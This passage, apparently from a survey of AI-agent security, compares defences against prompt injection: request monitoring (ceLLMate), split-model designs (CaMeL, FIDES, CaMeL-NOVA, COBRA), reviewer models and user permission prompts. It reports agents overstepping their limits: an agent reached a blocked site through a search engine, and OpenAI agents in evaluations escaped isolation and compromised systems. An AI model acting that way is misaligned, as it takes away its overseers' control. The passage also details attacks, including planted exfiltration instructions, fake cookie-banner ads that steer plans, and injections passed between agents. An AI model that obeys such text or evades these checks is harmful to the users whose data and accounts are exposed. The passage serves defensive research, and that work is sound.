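Forbidding particular actions isn't enough, because an agent can usually reach the same page in other ways. Meng and colleagues studied a real attack in which a public bug report on GitHub contained instructions for OpenAI's Operator agent to get the user's private email address from Hacker News, a discussion site. When they blocked a different agent from going directly to Hacker News in their own early experiments, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked on the result.

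An attacker can also exploit the delay between checking an action and carrying it out. A monitor might approve a click on a harmless button, and the page could then replace that button with a different one before the agent clicks.

### How ceLLMate checks requests

Meng and colleagues' system, ceLLMate, checks the requests that the browser sends as a result of the agent's clicks, not the clicks themselves. A website's server can't place an order or delete a project until the browser sends it a request, usually in HTTP, the web's standard protocol. Each HTTP request has an address and a method, such as GET to fetch something or POST to submit something.

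These requests have much clearer meanings than clicks, but a monitor still has to know what each one does on a particular website. The system gets this information from an *agent sitemap*, a file that lists a site's requests and names the action each one performs. The website's developers would normally write it and publish it on the site. For the Amazon example, part of the sitemap and the rules based on it might look like this:

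| Request | Action named in the sitemap | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| GET the cart page | View cart | Allow |
| POST to the cart page | Update cart | Allow |
| POST to the page that submits the order | Place order | Allow if the total is no more than $50 |

In the GitLab example, the attacker wants to add an SSH key, which would give the attacker continuing access to the programmer's code. The system blocks this as follows:

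1. GitLab's sitemap identifies a POST request to `/-/user_settings/ssh_keys` as the action of adding an SSH key.
2. Before the agent starts, the programmer confirms rules that let it read and comment on bug reports.
3. The hijacked agent tries to add the attacker's key. It might go through a menu, follow a link or enter the address of the settings page directly.
4. If it gets as far as submitting the key, the browser has to send the same POST request, whichever route the agent took.
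5. The system intercepts the request, finds that the rules don't allow it and blocks it before it reaches GitLab.

A page that swaps one button for another gains nothing, because ceLLMate judges the request that the new button sends. (A language model helps choose the rules for each task, but it works from the user's request and never reads the web page.)

Some rules need more information than the request contains. Amazon's order request doesn't include the total, which appears only on the checkout page, so the system reads it there and stores it until the order request arrives. The system can also count requests, because an agent limited to $50 per order could otherwise place two $49 orders. It also slows the agent down between actions so that the agent can't change the quantity and place the order before the page shows the new total.

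This makes the spending limit easier to bypass than the rule against adding keys. Meng and colleagues assume that an agent can only act within the page, for example by clicking and typing, and can't use the developer tools, but Claude for Chrome could run its own JavaScript in pages when Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested it. A hijacked agent with that ability might change the displayed total to $10 before ceLLMate read it. The request to add an SSH key, though, would look the same no matter how the agent produced it.

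### Blocking a fully hijacked agent

The WASP benchmark tests whether browser agents resist prompt injection. When Meng and colleagues repeated its attacks, fewer than 17 percent succeeded against OpenAI's o1 model and fewer than 7 percent against the other models. It is hard to evaluate a sandbox with attacks that fail this often, because the model stops most of them before they reach the sandbox.

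The team therefore assumed that the attacker had already succeeded. They replaced the agent with 12 scripts, one for each of WASP's attacker goals on GitLab. The goals included stealing access tokens, deleting projects, adding the attacker's SSH key and giving the attacker access to a project. The user's task was to comment on a bug report or upvote it, so the rules let the agent only read and write bug reports.

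The system blocked all 12 attacks. This is the right kind of test for assume-compromise design because the result doesn't depend on how well any model resists injections. It is also a fairly easy test, since every attack's goal needed an action that the rules forbade. It confirms that the interception worked on those requests but doesn't measure how many real attacks would need a forbidden request.

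The team left out WASP's other attacks, which take place on Reddit. Most of them make the agent post phishing links or harass people. ceLLMate would let these comments through because posting a comment is a legitimate action on Reddit and only the text is harmful. It would also let a secret into the GitLab comment, because it doesn't check what a comment says or track where its contents came from.

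To measure the cost, the researchers timed a series of 11 page visits on GitLab and repeated it 30 times. The delay grew with the number of entries in the sitemap:

| Entries in the sitemap | Total time | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Without ceLLMate | 13.93 seconds | |
| 100 | 14.94 seconds | 7.25% |
| 200 | 15.35 seconds | 10.10% |
| 300 | 16.02 seconds | 15.0% |

GitLab documents about 190 operations that other software can request, so the middle row is probably closest to a realistic sitemap. The extra second and a half is spread over 11 page visits, and agents usually wait far longer for the model to choose each action. The system also used about 25 megabytes of memory. Neither the delay nor the memory use seems likely to discourage anyone from using it.

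### Who would write the sitemaps?

The larger burden falls on website developers, who have to list every action on a site that affects security and update the list when the site changes. Meng and colleagues wrote a GitLab sitemap by hand that covered 51 operations on projects. They compare the work to writing documentation for programmers and hope that tools will eventually automate it.

Meng and colleagues argue that developers have good reasons to publish sitemaps, since they want to protect their users and already publish other security rules for browsers to enforce. Websites could instead offer agents a special interface with clearly named actions such as "search for a product". Meng and colleagues doubt that this will happen soon, noting that most websites took about two decades to adopt encrypted connections. Sitemaps require less work than a new interface, but their adoption could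 also be slow because it depends on a very large number of websites making a change.

Website developers don't have to do all of this themselves. A company could write sitemaps for the sites its employees use, or volunteers could maintain them, as they do with the lists ad blockers use. But an outsider may not know every request a site accepts and could miss a dangerous one.

By default, the system blocks agents from acting on unrelated websites, but it can't reliably evaluate an action that a site's own sitemap omits or describes wrongly. If the sitemap is incomplete or incorrect, users may get no more protection than they have today.

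Some websites also communicate with their servers through WebSockets, connections that stay open so that a page can update immediately. These messages often use formats specific to one website, and ceLLMate doesn't check them. It wouldn't protect a shared document that saves each keystroke this way.

The prototype is a Chrome extension, so it also depends on other extensions not interfering with its control of requests. Building the check into the browser would remove that weakness, but only a browser developer such as Google could easily distribute that version.

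### Would a capable agent simply escape?

Every limit described here fails if an agent can break the software that enforces it. Some critics expect this to happen more often as models improve, because a capable enough agent will find flaws in any sandbox. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in internal evaluations got past their isolation and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had turned off some of the models' own safeguards, but no outside attacker was directing the agents.

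*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the isolation in that case was incomplete. Its checks did not cover every route, so it lacked what Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation. On this view, the incident showed that OpenAI had built the containment badly, not that containment can't work.

This kind of design already assumes a capable attacker. Chromium's engineers assumed in 2008 that a skilled attacker could run any code in the renderer, and an operating system's kernel has to handle whatever requests a hostile program sends it. The paper proposes that designers treat the model the same way, as a possible attacker of the monitor, whether someone has hijacked the model or it is pursuing a bad goal of its own.

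An escape means that some route went unchecked, so anyone can call the mediation incomplete afterward. That explanation helps engineers repair the system, but they can't use it to predict whether the next system has another gap. For that, they need evidence they can examine before an escape, such as a small trusted computing base, a narrow set of permitted requests and a long record of surviving attacks.

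By those standards, agents are harder to contain than renderers. A renderer needs only a few services from the browser process, and attackers have still escaped Chrome's sandbox through flaws in the operating system and the hardware. A programming agent may need a shell, dozens of tools and the ability to download third-party software. The paper acknowledges that complete mediation is difficult to build and check, particularly when it depends on large, general-purpose services.

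A working escape from Chrome's sandbox has usually taken expert effort to develop, so attackers have had reason to save it for valuable targets. An agent capable enough to find escapes itself might look for one during an ordinary task whenever the sandbox blocked its work.

Explicit rules have an advantage over training because engineers can examine them before anything goes wrong. Engineers can work out which rule would permit or refuse a given action and look for routes that no rule covers.

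The reply therefore shows that containment isn't pointless, but it doesn't show that any particular sandbox will hold a very capable agent. The objection is most serious for an agent on an isolated machine with no private data or logins, because that agent has to escape before it can do much harm. A browser agent that can already use its owner's email and bank accounts may not need to escape to do harm.

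## Can the model that reads pages be kept from deciding?

With a request monitor such as ceLLMate, the model that reads an attacker's text still chooses what the agent does next. Chromium's designers faced a similar problem with web pages and split the browser so that the part that parsed pages could not open the user's files. Several research teams have tried to split agents the same way, so that one model reads what strangers have written and another, which never sees that text, decides what to do.

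### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023) proposed an early version in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A *privileged model* takes the user's request and can use tools, for example to send email. A *quarantined model* reads untrusted text and has no tools. The controller, an ordinary program, sits between them, carries out the privileged model's requests and stores the results under names such as `$VAR1`.

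Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model issues a command to fetch the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`. The privileged model then issues a command to summarise `$VAR1`, so the controller passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the output as `$VAR2`. The privileged model's last command is to show `$VAR2` to the user. It directs every step without reading the email or the summary, much as Chromium's browser process displays a website's icon without decoding the file.

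If an email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't delete anything. The privileged model may see the quarantined model's answer only if it comes from a fixed list, such as a set of categories, because the controller can then check that the answer contains no other text.

The quarantined model can still write a misleading summary. Willison imagined one that persuades the user to paste private text into an attacker's website in return for a picture of a monkey. He called his own proposal "pretty bad" because it would make assistants harder to build and worse to use, and because one mistake that let untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection.

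### How CaMeL sends Bob a document

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) points out another weakness and describes a system called CaMeL that addresses it. Willison (2025) goes through the paper's example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

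The privileged model can't read the notes, so the quarantined model has to find the address. An attacker who can write in the notes could add an instruction to return the attacker's address instead. Willison's original design would then carry out every step as planned and send the document there.

In CaMeL, the privileged model writes the whole plan as a program before any model reads the notes. It uses a restricted form of Python, which language models already write well. In simplified form, the plan might look like this:

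```python
notes = find_meeting_notes()
title = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is also ordinary software, then runs the program:

1. It fetches the notes and labels them with their source and the people allowed to read them.
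2. It gives the notes to the quarantined model and stores the two answers. Because `title` and `address` came from the notes, the interpreter records that they depend on an untrusted source.
3. It fetches the document and labels it too. Suppose the user's drive shows that only the user and Bob may read it.
4. Before sending the email, it compares the labels with a policy. The policy might require the recipient to be someone who may already read the document.
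5. If the address is Bob's, the email goes out. If it is the attacker's, the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user to approve it.

CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, though they describe data rather than grant access as Hardy's do. The quarantined model can return any address, but it can't change the labels. Similarly, Chrome's browser process relies on its own records when a renderer misreports its site.

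The attacker could instead change the title in the notes to that of another document Bob is also allowed to read. This policy would then let the agent send Bob the wrong file.

### What does CaMeL guarantee?

CaMeL's central guarantee is *control-flow integrity*, which means that the agent can take only the actions in a plan that the privileged model wrote from the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Text in the meeting notes cannot add a step that forwards the user's inbox, however persuasive it is.

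Untrusted text can still supply a false value to a permitted step, like the address in the example. If the plan contains a choice, such as "if the meeting is on Friday, book a room", the text can also determine which branch runs. Even if an attacker completely controls the quarantined model, the agent still carries out the user's plan. CaMeL therefore makes an agent very hard to hijack, but it does much less to prevent false information from affecting how the agent carries out the plan.

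The policies provide the protection against false values, but Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that users must specify and maintain them. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any design that expects ordinary users to think about security policies.

The guarantee also depends on the interpreter, which is part of the trusted computing base. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) discusses a flaw in how the interpreter tracks data. Suppose a program starts with `urgent = False` and changes the value to `True` only if an email mentions a deadline. If the email doesn't mention one, the interpreter may still treat `urgent` as trusted, even though its value reveals that the email contains no deadline. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing Python with a simpler language designed for security, because several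 of Python's features make it hard to prove where information can go.

### Fewer attacks and fewer completed tasks

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, and wrote that it "effectively solves" the benchmark. But *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that such designs have lowered the task completion rate on AgentDojo by up to 30 percent.

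Peters-Gill and colleagues ran a later test with five models. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several specialised agents, each running CaMeL, and added an agent to coordinate them. They then ran 949 attacks against each model, with and without CaMeL:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
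| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help, so this benchmark can't show what CaMeL would add. The team ran CaMeL without any policies, so the results measure only how well it protects the plan. The replication is useful but not fully independent, because Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's designers, is a co-author.

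All of the attacks that still succeeded exploited the way agents gave each other work. In a separate demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent never read it, but its program pasted the summary, which contained the planted instruction, into a message giving another agent its task. The second agent's privileged model treated the whole message as a request from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues then changed the system so that agents pass instructions and data separately, and no attack in the benchmark succeeded after that.

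The split also made agents less useful. On a different benchmark, with 112 tasks in industrial maintenance, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Most failures occurred because the plan was fixed too early. An ordinary agent can add a step in response to a result, but a CaMeL agent can take that step only if the privileged model included it in the plan beforehand.

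Some requests leave almost nothing to plan in advance. If a user asks an agent to complete today's to-do list, the privileged model can't write the steps without reading the list.

### Why labels spread in FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, a more flexible system. Its planning model chooses one step at a time and can request to read a result before choosing the next. FIDES labels all data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it.

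When the agent combines data, the result's label includes the restrictions on every input. Trusted text combined with untrusted text becomes untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

This rule has drastic effects when a language model reads the data, because the model mixes everything it reads and FIDES has to assume that all of it influenced the answer. If an agent reads one email from a stranger during a long task, every later decision counts as untrusted because the email remains in the conversation. A policy that allows only trusted decisions to send messages or move money will then block all such actions, including those the user asked for.

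FIDES slows this spread by hiding untrusted results in variables, as Willison's controller does. The planning model can pass a variable to a tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model answer a narrow question about it. The label also records the answer's type. A policy may allow a yes or no from an untrusted email, since one word can't carry a new instruction, but block a free-text answer. This doesn't stop an attack that only needs the answer to be "yes".

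With its policies on, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. Without them, some attacks succeeded, so hiding the text was not enough.

Kolluri and colleagues, who also work on FIDES, think the usual comparisons overstate how much these designs reduce an agent's usefulness. Researchers have generally required the protected agent to finish tasks without human approval, while letting the unprotected agent take any action. Commercial agents often ask for approval before important actions, so the team counted the approvals each design needed. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asked before every important action needed an average of 48.2 approvals over the tasks it completed in the benchmark. FIDES needed 18.8 and completed a similar share of tasks. When no approvals were allowed, the ordinary agent completed 24.3 percent of the tasks and FIDES completed 50.1 percent.

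The improved planner, Prudentia, reached 59.1 percent. It has access to the policies and tries to plan around them. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text, so that a to-do list with ten items needs one approval instead of ten. This saves the user effort but makes that approval riskier, because text the user has vouched for can influence everything the agent does afterwards.

### Planning for a screen the planner can't see

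Christodorescu and colleagues note that CaMeL and FIDES are designed on the assumption that an agent's tools have clear meanings, which is true of `send_email` but not of a click. An agent that operates a computer by clicking normally looks at the screen before each action. If the planner is not allowed to see the screen, it has to plan for whatever might be there.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to work this way, in a version called CaMeL-NOVA. Each part of the plan observes, verifies and then acts. For example, a quarantined vision model describes the screen, and the program checks whether the description includes a cookie banner. If it does, the vision model finds the button that closes the banner and the program clicks it. If not, the program moves on. The privileged model writes both branches in advance and receives no information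 about which one runs.

These plans are much longer than those for agents with named tools. The average CaMeL-NOVA plan had 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for AgentDojo. About half the steps in a plan are fallbacks that don't run.

Foerster and colleagues report that their design retains up to 57 percent of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. The figure comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without the defence. With CaMeL-NOVA, the model completed 62 of them given five tries at each, but only 31, or 28 percent, on the first try. Counting the best of five assumes someone can recognise the successful attempt. On a real computer, a failed attempt might already have deleted a file or sent a message.

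A small open model, UI-TARS, appeared to improve with the defence, from 24.4 to 29.0 percent of tasks, but it had up to three tries and a much stronger model to write its plans. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) provides a more even comparison, using COBRA, a later system that divides the work in the same way. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0 percent of 361 tasks as an ordinary agent and 38.8 percent when it filled both roles in COBRA, with up to five tries both times.

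CaMeL-NOVA used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it sent the planner the full history again at every step.

### How does a page steer an agent down the wrong branch?

Most plans for browsing the web include a step for closing cookie banners. An attacker can take advantage of this by buying an advertisement that looks like one:

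1. The agent opens an honest website that displays the advertisement.
2. The plan asks the vision model to find a cookie banner, and the model gives the position of the button in the advertisement.
3. The program takes the branch for closing a banner and clicks there.
4. The click opens the attacker's website.

Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. The page misleads the agent about what is on the screen, so the agent takes a branch of its plan that the user would not have wanted in that situation. Control-flow integrity still holds, because the plan included the click. Cookie banners suit the attacker because the agent handles them in almost every task. Redirecting a bank transfer would usually require the attacker to predict more of the plan and mislead the vision model several times.

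The researchers tried two defences. The first compared the screenshot with the page's underlying code. It caught the fake banner when the code labelled the frame as an advertisement, but failed with a type of advertisement that let the attacker present the frame as a cookie notice. The second used other models to check the vision model's answers, but they had trouble telling fake banners from real ones. In another attack, small changes to an advertisement's pixels made the vision model give a false answer that passed both kinds of check.

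Zingrillo and colleagues later built a benchmark of attacks that steer which branch a plan takes or supply false values, in tasks like bank transfers and changes to a patient's dose. Of 74 attacks, 67 succeeded against an ordinary agent and 65 against CaMeL-NOVA. Splitting the agent made almost no difference because the attacks didn't need to add a step to the plan. Both agents used UI-TARS to read the screen, so a stronger model might be fooled less often. CaMeL-NOVA also had no policies on values, because its designers could not attach a useful rule to a click.

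### Does ceLLMate neutralise branch steering?

Meng and colleagues write that ceLLMate "explicitly neutralizes" branch steering. ceLLMate checks the request a click produces, so it should stop the fake cookie banner if the attacker's website is not part of the task.

But suppose a bank employee asks an agent to approve or reject loan applications based on the attached documents. The agent needs permission for both actions. An applicant who forges a payslip can steer the agent into approving a loan, and ceLLMate would let the request through. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not track whether untrusted text influenced a request. The claim is therefore too broad. ceLLMate limits which actions the agent can take, but an attacker can still steer it among the permitted ones.

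Zingrillo and colleagues also point out that if permissions last for the whole task, a misleading review on a page could divert the agent while it still holds permissions meant for a different part of the job. COBRA gives each branch of the plan its own permissions and removes them when the branch ends. It checks requests with a modified version of ceLLMate's software.

Their results do support checking requests. When COBRA limited only which websites the agent could contact, 14 of 19 attacks from the WASP benchmark succeeded, all within a permitted site, but none succeeded with ceLLMate's sitemaps. COBRA also blocked all 199 attacks in the team's own benchmark while keeping 97 percent of the agent's usefulness on harmless tasks. This result is weaker evidence, because the team designed each group of attacks to test one of COBRA's protections. A language model writes the permissions for each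 branch. In 30 cases the researchers checked by hand, it got 28 right, and one of its two mistakes would have allowed an unauthorised action.

COBRA does not establish whether a branch's condition is true. Its planner is meant to ask the user when permission for an action depends on something only an untrusted page can confirm, or when an important value is missing. For example, when the researchers told it to send an order to the customer's saved delivery address, it asked them to supply the address. They tested 11 tasks of this kind with honest records, and COBRA completed 10 when the simulated user typed in the missing value. When the user told it to rely on the saved record instead, it stopped every time without finishing. A system this strict would probably ask for Bob's email address too, and the user would have to open the meeting notes to find it.

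## Who decides what a task permits?

ceLLMate and Chrome's Agent Origin Sets can enforce a policy only after somebody has written it. Browser designers had to do this once. Under the same-origin policy, a page can't read another origin's data whether the user opened it to check a bank balance or to read the news, so the browser never needs to know what the user is trying to do. An agent's permissions depend on what its user has just asked for, so each request needs a new policy.

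Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a programmer who tells a browser agent to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". (An issue on GitLab is a bug report or other piece of work.) The agent needs to open issue 745 and write in its comment box. Under least privilege, it should have no access to anything else on GitLab or in the programmer's browser session.

The developer of an Android app can choose its permissions in advance, because the app does a fixed set of jobs and anyone with its code can check which permissions those jobs need. When a programmer asks an agent to comment on issue 745, no one has written a program for that task, so the programmer's sentence is the only description of it.

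Now suppose the programmer follows up with "summarize issue 745 for me". The agent still has to read the issue but no longer needs the comment box, so a strict policy would revoke access to it. But the agent has already read the issue, which may contain an attacker's text. If the system uses the whole conversation to choose the new permissions, the attacker can influence the choice. The system could instead clear the conversation and start from the new request. Christodorescu and colleagues consider this secure, but the agent forgets everything it has learned. They leave open how to change a policy safely while untrusted text remains in the conversation.

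The agent may also find that issue 745 depends on another issue, and a good summary would cover both. The programmer never mentioned the second issue, and an attacker could write a similar cross-reference to lead the agent somewhere else. Christodorescu and colleagues think a useful change of plan differs from a prompt injection in who wrote the text that prompted the change and how far the change goes. Current agents can't reliably tell who wrote that text.

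### Letting another model decide

Chrome gives much of this work to models that don't read the page. The gating function, which decides which origins a task needs, is one of these trusted components. The other is the User Alignment Critic, which Parker describes as a separate model that checks every action before it happens:

1. The planning model reads the user's request and the web page, and proposes an action, such as adding a T-shirt to the cart.
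2. The critic receives a description of the action but none of the page's unfiltered content. It decides whether the action serves the user's goal.
3. If it does, Chrome carries out the action. If not, the critic vetoes it and tells the planning model why.
4. After repeated vetoes, the planning model can hand control back to the user.

A variant of the critic checks new origins in Chrome. Parker gives no error rate for any of these checks, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner found it unclear how Chrome decides what is relevant or how well that decision withstands malicious input.

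Hiding the page keeps an attacker from giving the critic instructions directly, but it also keeps the critic from checking anything that only the page would reveal. If the agent proposes buying a particular charger, the critic can confirm that the user wanted a charger but can't tell that the listing is for a different model of phone. The attacker also keeps some indirect influence, because the planning model has read the page and may have copied a name or an address from it into the proposed action. Parker accepts that the critic has less context but argues that approving or rejecting an action is simpler than planning one.

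Claude Code's Auto Mode involves a similar trade-off. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the model that reviews actions receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the files and web pages the agent has read, or the agent's own explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. Suppose a user writes "cancel my job", and the agent picks the job with the closest name from a list of running jobs. The reviewing model doesn't receive the list, so it can't check whether the agent found that job there or made it up.

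When Anthropic's engineers showed the reviewing model everything, including this material, it became worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request, perhaps because the agent's account influenced its judgment. This result may not hold in a browser, where the meaning of a click depends on the page, whereas a command to delete a folder means much the same thing wherever the agent got the idea.

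A harmful command can also look ordinary. Willison imagines a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some model files before running the tests. The download program then steals the user's data. Fetching files before a test is routine, and Willison doesn't see how any version of Auto Mode could stop this.

### How often do models choose correctly?

ceLLMate makes the model's job easier by having it choose from a list of ready-made policies, such as "allow purchase if total amount is less than or equal to" some limit. The model first works out which websites the request involves. For each site, it then selects the smallest set of policies that would allow the task and fills in details such as the spending limit. It sees only the user's request and the descriptions of the policies. The user can adjust the selection before approving it, and the permissions then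 stay fixed until the user changes them.

Meng and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 209 tasks, for which two researchers had worked out the correct policies. The ranges below run from the worst model to the best:

| Type of website | Tasks | Correct policies | Correct policies and details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 149 | 96.6–99.3% | 81.3–96.9% (32 tasks) |
| Travel | 36 | 94.4–100% | 100% (5 tasks) |
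| Version control, such as GitLab | 24 | 95.8–100% | Not tested |

The models made three kinds of errors. When a user asked to add a sofa costing less than $300 to a wishlist, one model confused the wishlist with a shopping cart and chose the policy for carts. Models also sometimes granted permissions for optional steps that nobody had requested. At other times they left out a permission the task needed. For example, one model allowed the agent to create a list but not to rename it, although the user had asked for both.

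These requests were fairly clear because the team had rewritten tasks from an existing benchmark to name the website naturally and include realistic limits. If someone just writes "purchase a coffee maker", ceLLMate grants no permissions, because the request doesn't identify a shop. This is a safe default, but people often write such requests.

Accuracy above 94 percent would be very poor for an ordinary trusted component. Christodorescu and colleagues ask the reader to imagine memory protection built on a processor that usually, but not always, blocks data from being executed. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison dismisses products advertised as catching 95 percent of prompt injections, because in web security that is "very much a failing grade".

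However, how dangerous these errors are depends on whether an attacker can search for them. An attacker can try one action after another against Chrome's critic. ceLLMate's attacker doesn't write the user's request, so they can't search for wording that makes the model choose badly. Some of ceLLMate's errors are also harmless to security, since a missing permission only stops the task. An excessive permission matters only if an attack on that task needs it. Across millions of tasks, some attacks would need one, but a 5 percent error rate is much less alarming in ceLLMate's policy selection than in Chrome's critic.

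Anthropic's published figures show how hard it is for a model to judge what a user has authorised. In an early test, Auto Mode let through 17 percent of 52 real actions that had gone too far and blocked only 0.4 percent of ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. In one case, a user had written "Clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, and the model treated this as consent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried changing the model's instructions to fix this but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

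Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a harsher early test, with a miss rate of 81 percent over 128 scenarios. Those scenarios were ambiguous, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary work, but it still matters because ambiguity makes authorisation difficult.

A reviewing model can still prevent many attacks. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each in July 2026. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, 19.0 percent of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.8 percent with a reviewing model turned on. No attempt succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with Auto Mode, but only about 0.1 percent succeeded without it, so the test could barely measure the reviewing model's effect.

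### Asking the user

The user knows better than any model what the request meant, so Chrome asks for confirmation at several points. According to Parker, it always asks before the agent opens a site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banking and medical ones. It also asks before the agent signs in with a saved password, which is never directly exposed to the model. Before a purchase, a payment or a message, the agent is meant to pause and either get permission or have the user complete the step. Chrome checks the list with ordinary code, but the pause before a purchase can depend on a model identifying the next action as important.

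Confirmations protect users only if they read them, and research on older systems gives reason to doubt that they do. Michael and Roesner review this research in *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) and write that people often grant too many permissions when prompts overwhelm them.

Anthropic first reported that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 percent. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, since most commands are harmless. But the same users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude Code showed them, so they do refuse when the question seems worth their attention.

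Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each coding session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto Mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

The testers were working in a test environment, so they had less reason to be careful than they would on their own projects. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was making Auto Mode the default. But neither of these easily explains the decline within a session, which is what one would expect from fatigue. Willison accepts that Auto Mode is better than constant prompts, but notes that it still missed 11 percent of the commands. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

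The prompts are partly to blame. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most commercial agents ask people to approve a raw command on a single line, and that more informative displays, such as one showing a file before and after a change, are reserved for less frequent approvals. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The paper examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, an automatic setting had approved the action, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information.

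Clearer wording alone may not solve the problem. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of errands with 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Every prompt described the action in plain language. One group approved each action separately, another saw only the actions that a model had flagged, and a third wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

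| Method | Average prompts | Excess actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| User approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model flags actions for the user | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| User writes rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model had flagged all seven excess actions, but participants approved 46 percent of them anyway. The people who wrote rules mostly avoided deciding in advance by choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the excess actions when asked. Yan's participants reported feeling similarly in control whichever method they used.

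Participants in this study couldn't lose real money or data, and Yan added people to the rule-writing group after the random assignment. Some approvals may also have been sensible. Most participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. Even so, about a third of those who approved each action separately let the agent read private messages or bank transactions that the task didn't require.

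*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than a real preference. A system that learned from such approvals in order to prompt less often would keep allowing actions that the user had approved only because they were tired.

Even an attentive user may be unable to judge a permission prompt because, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, the necessary information may not be in the action itself. For instance, a user asked to approve emailing a file may need to know where the agent found the recipient's address.

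Commercial agents don't always make clear who decides what they may do. Michael and Roesner tried five of them in May and June 2026. Claude's chatbot, when set to "Needs approval", sometimes let a model approve an action, such as creating an email draft, without telling the user. ChatGPT's agent mode used a remote browser and offered no way to set permissions for that browser.

### Rules that don't need to understand the task

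Another approach is to forbid dangerous combinations of abilities whatever the user has asked for. Willison's *lethal trifecta* is a combination of three:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
- a way to send information out.

An agent that can read an attacker's instructions, access the user's data and send information out can leak that data to the attacker. Removing any one of these abilities prevents this kind of theft, even if the model follows every injected instruction. Willison generally recommends removing the ability to send information out, because that reduces the agent's usefulness least.

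OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which became available in June 2026, does roughly this for ChatGPT by limiting outgoing network requests. An injection can still make an answer wrong, but it has fewer ways to send data to an attacker. Willison likes the design because it uses fixed rules rather than a model that an attacker could fool. OpenAI's head of security described it as suited to people at higher risk, since it makes ChatGPT less useful.

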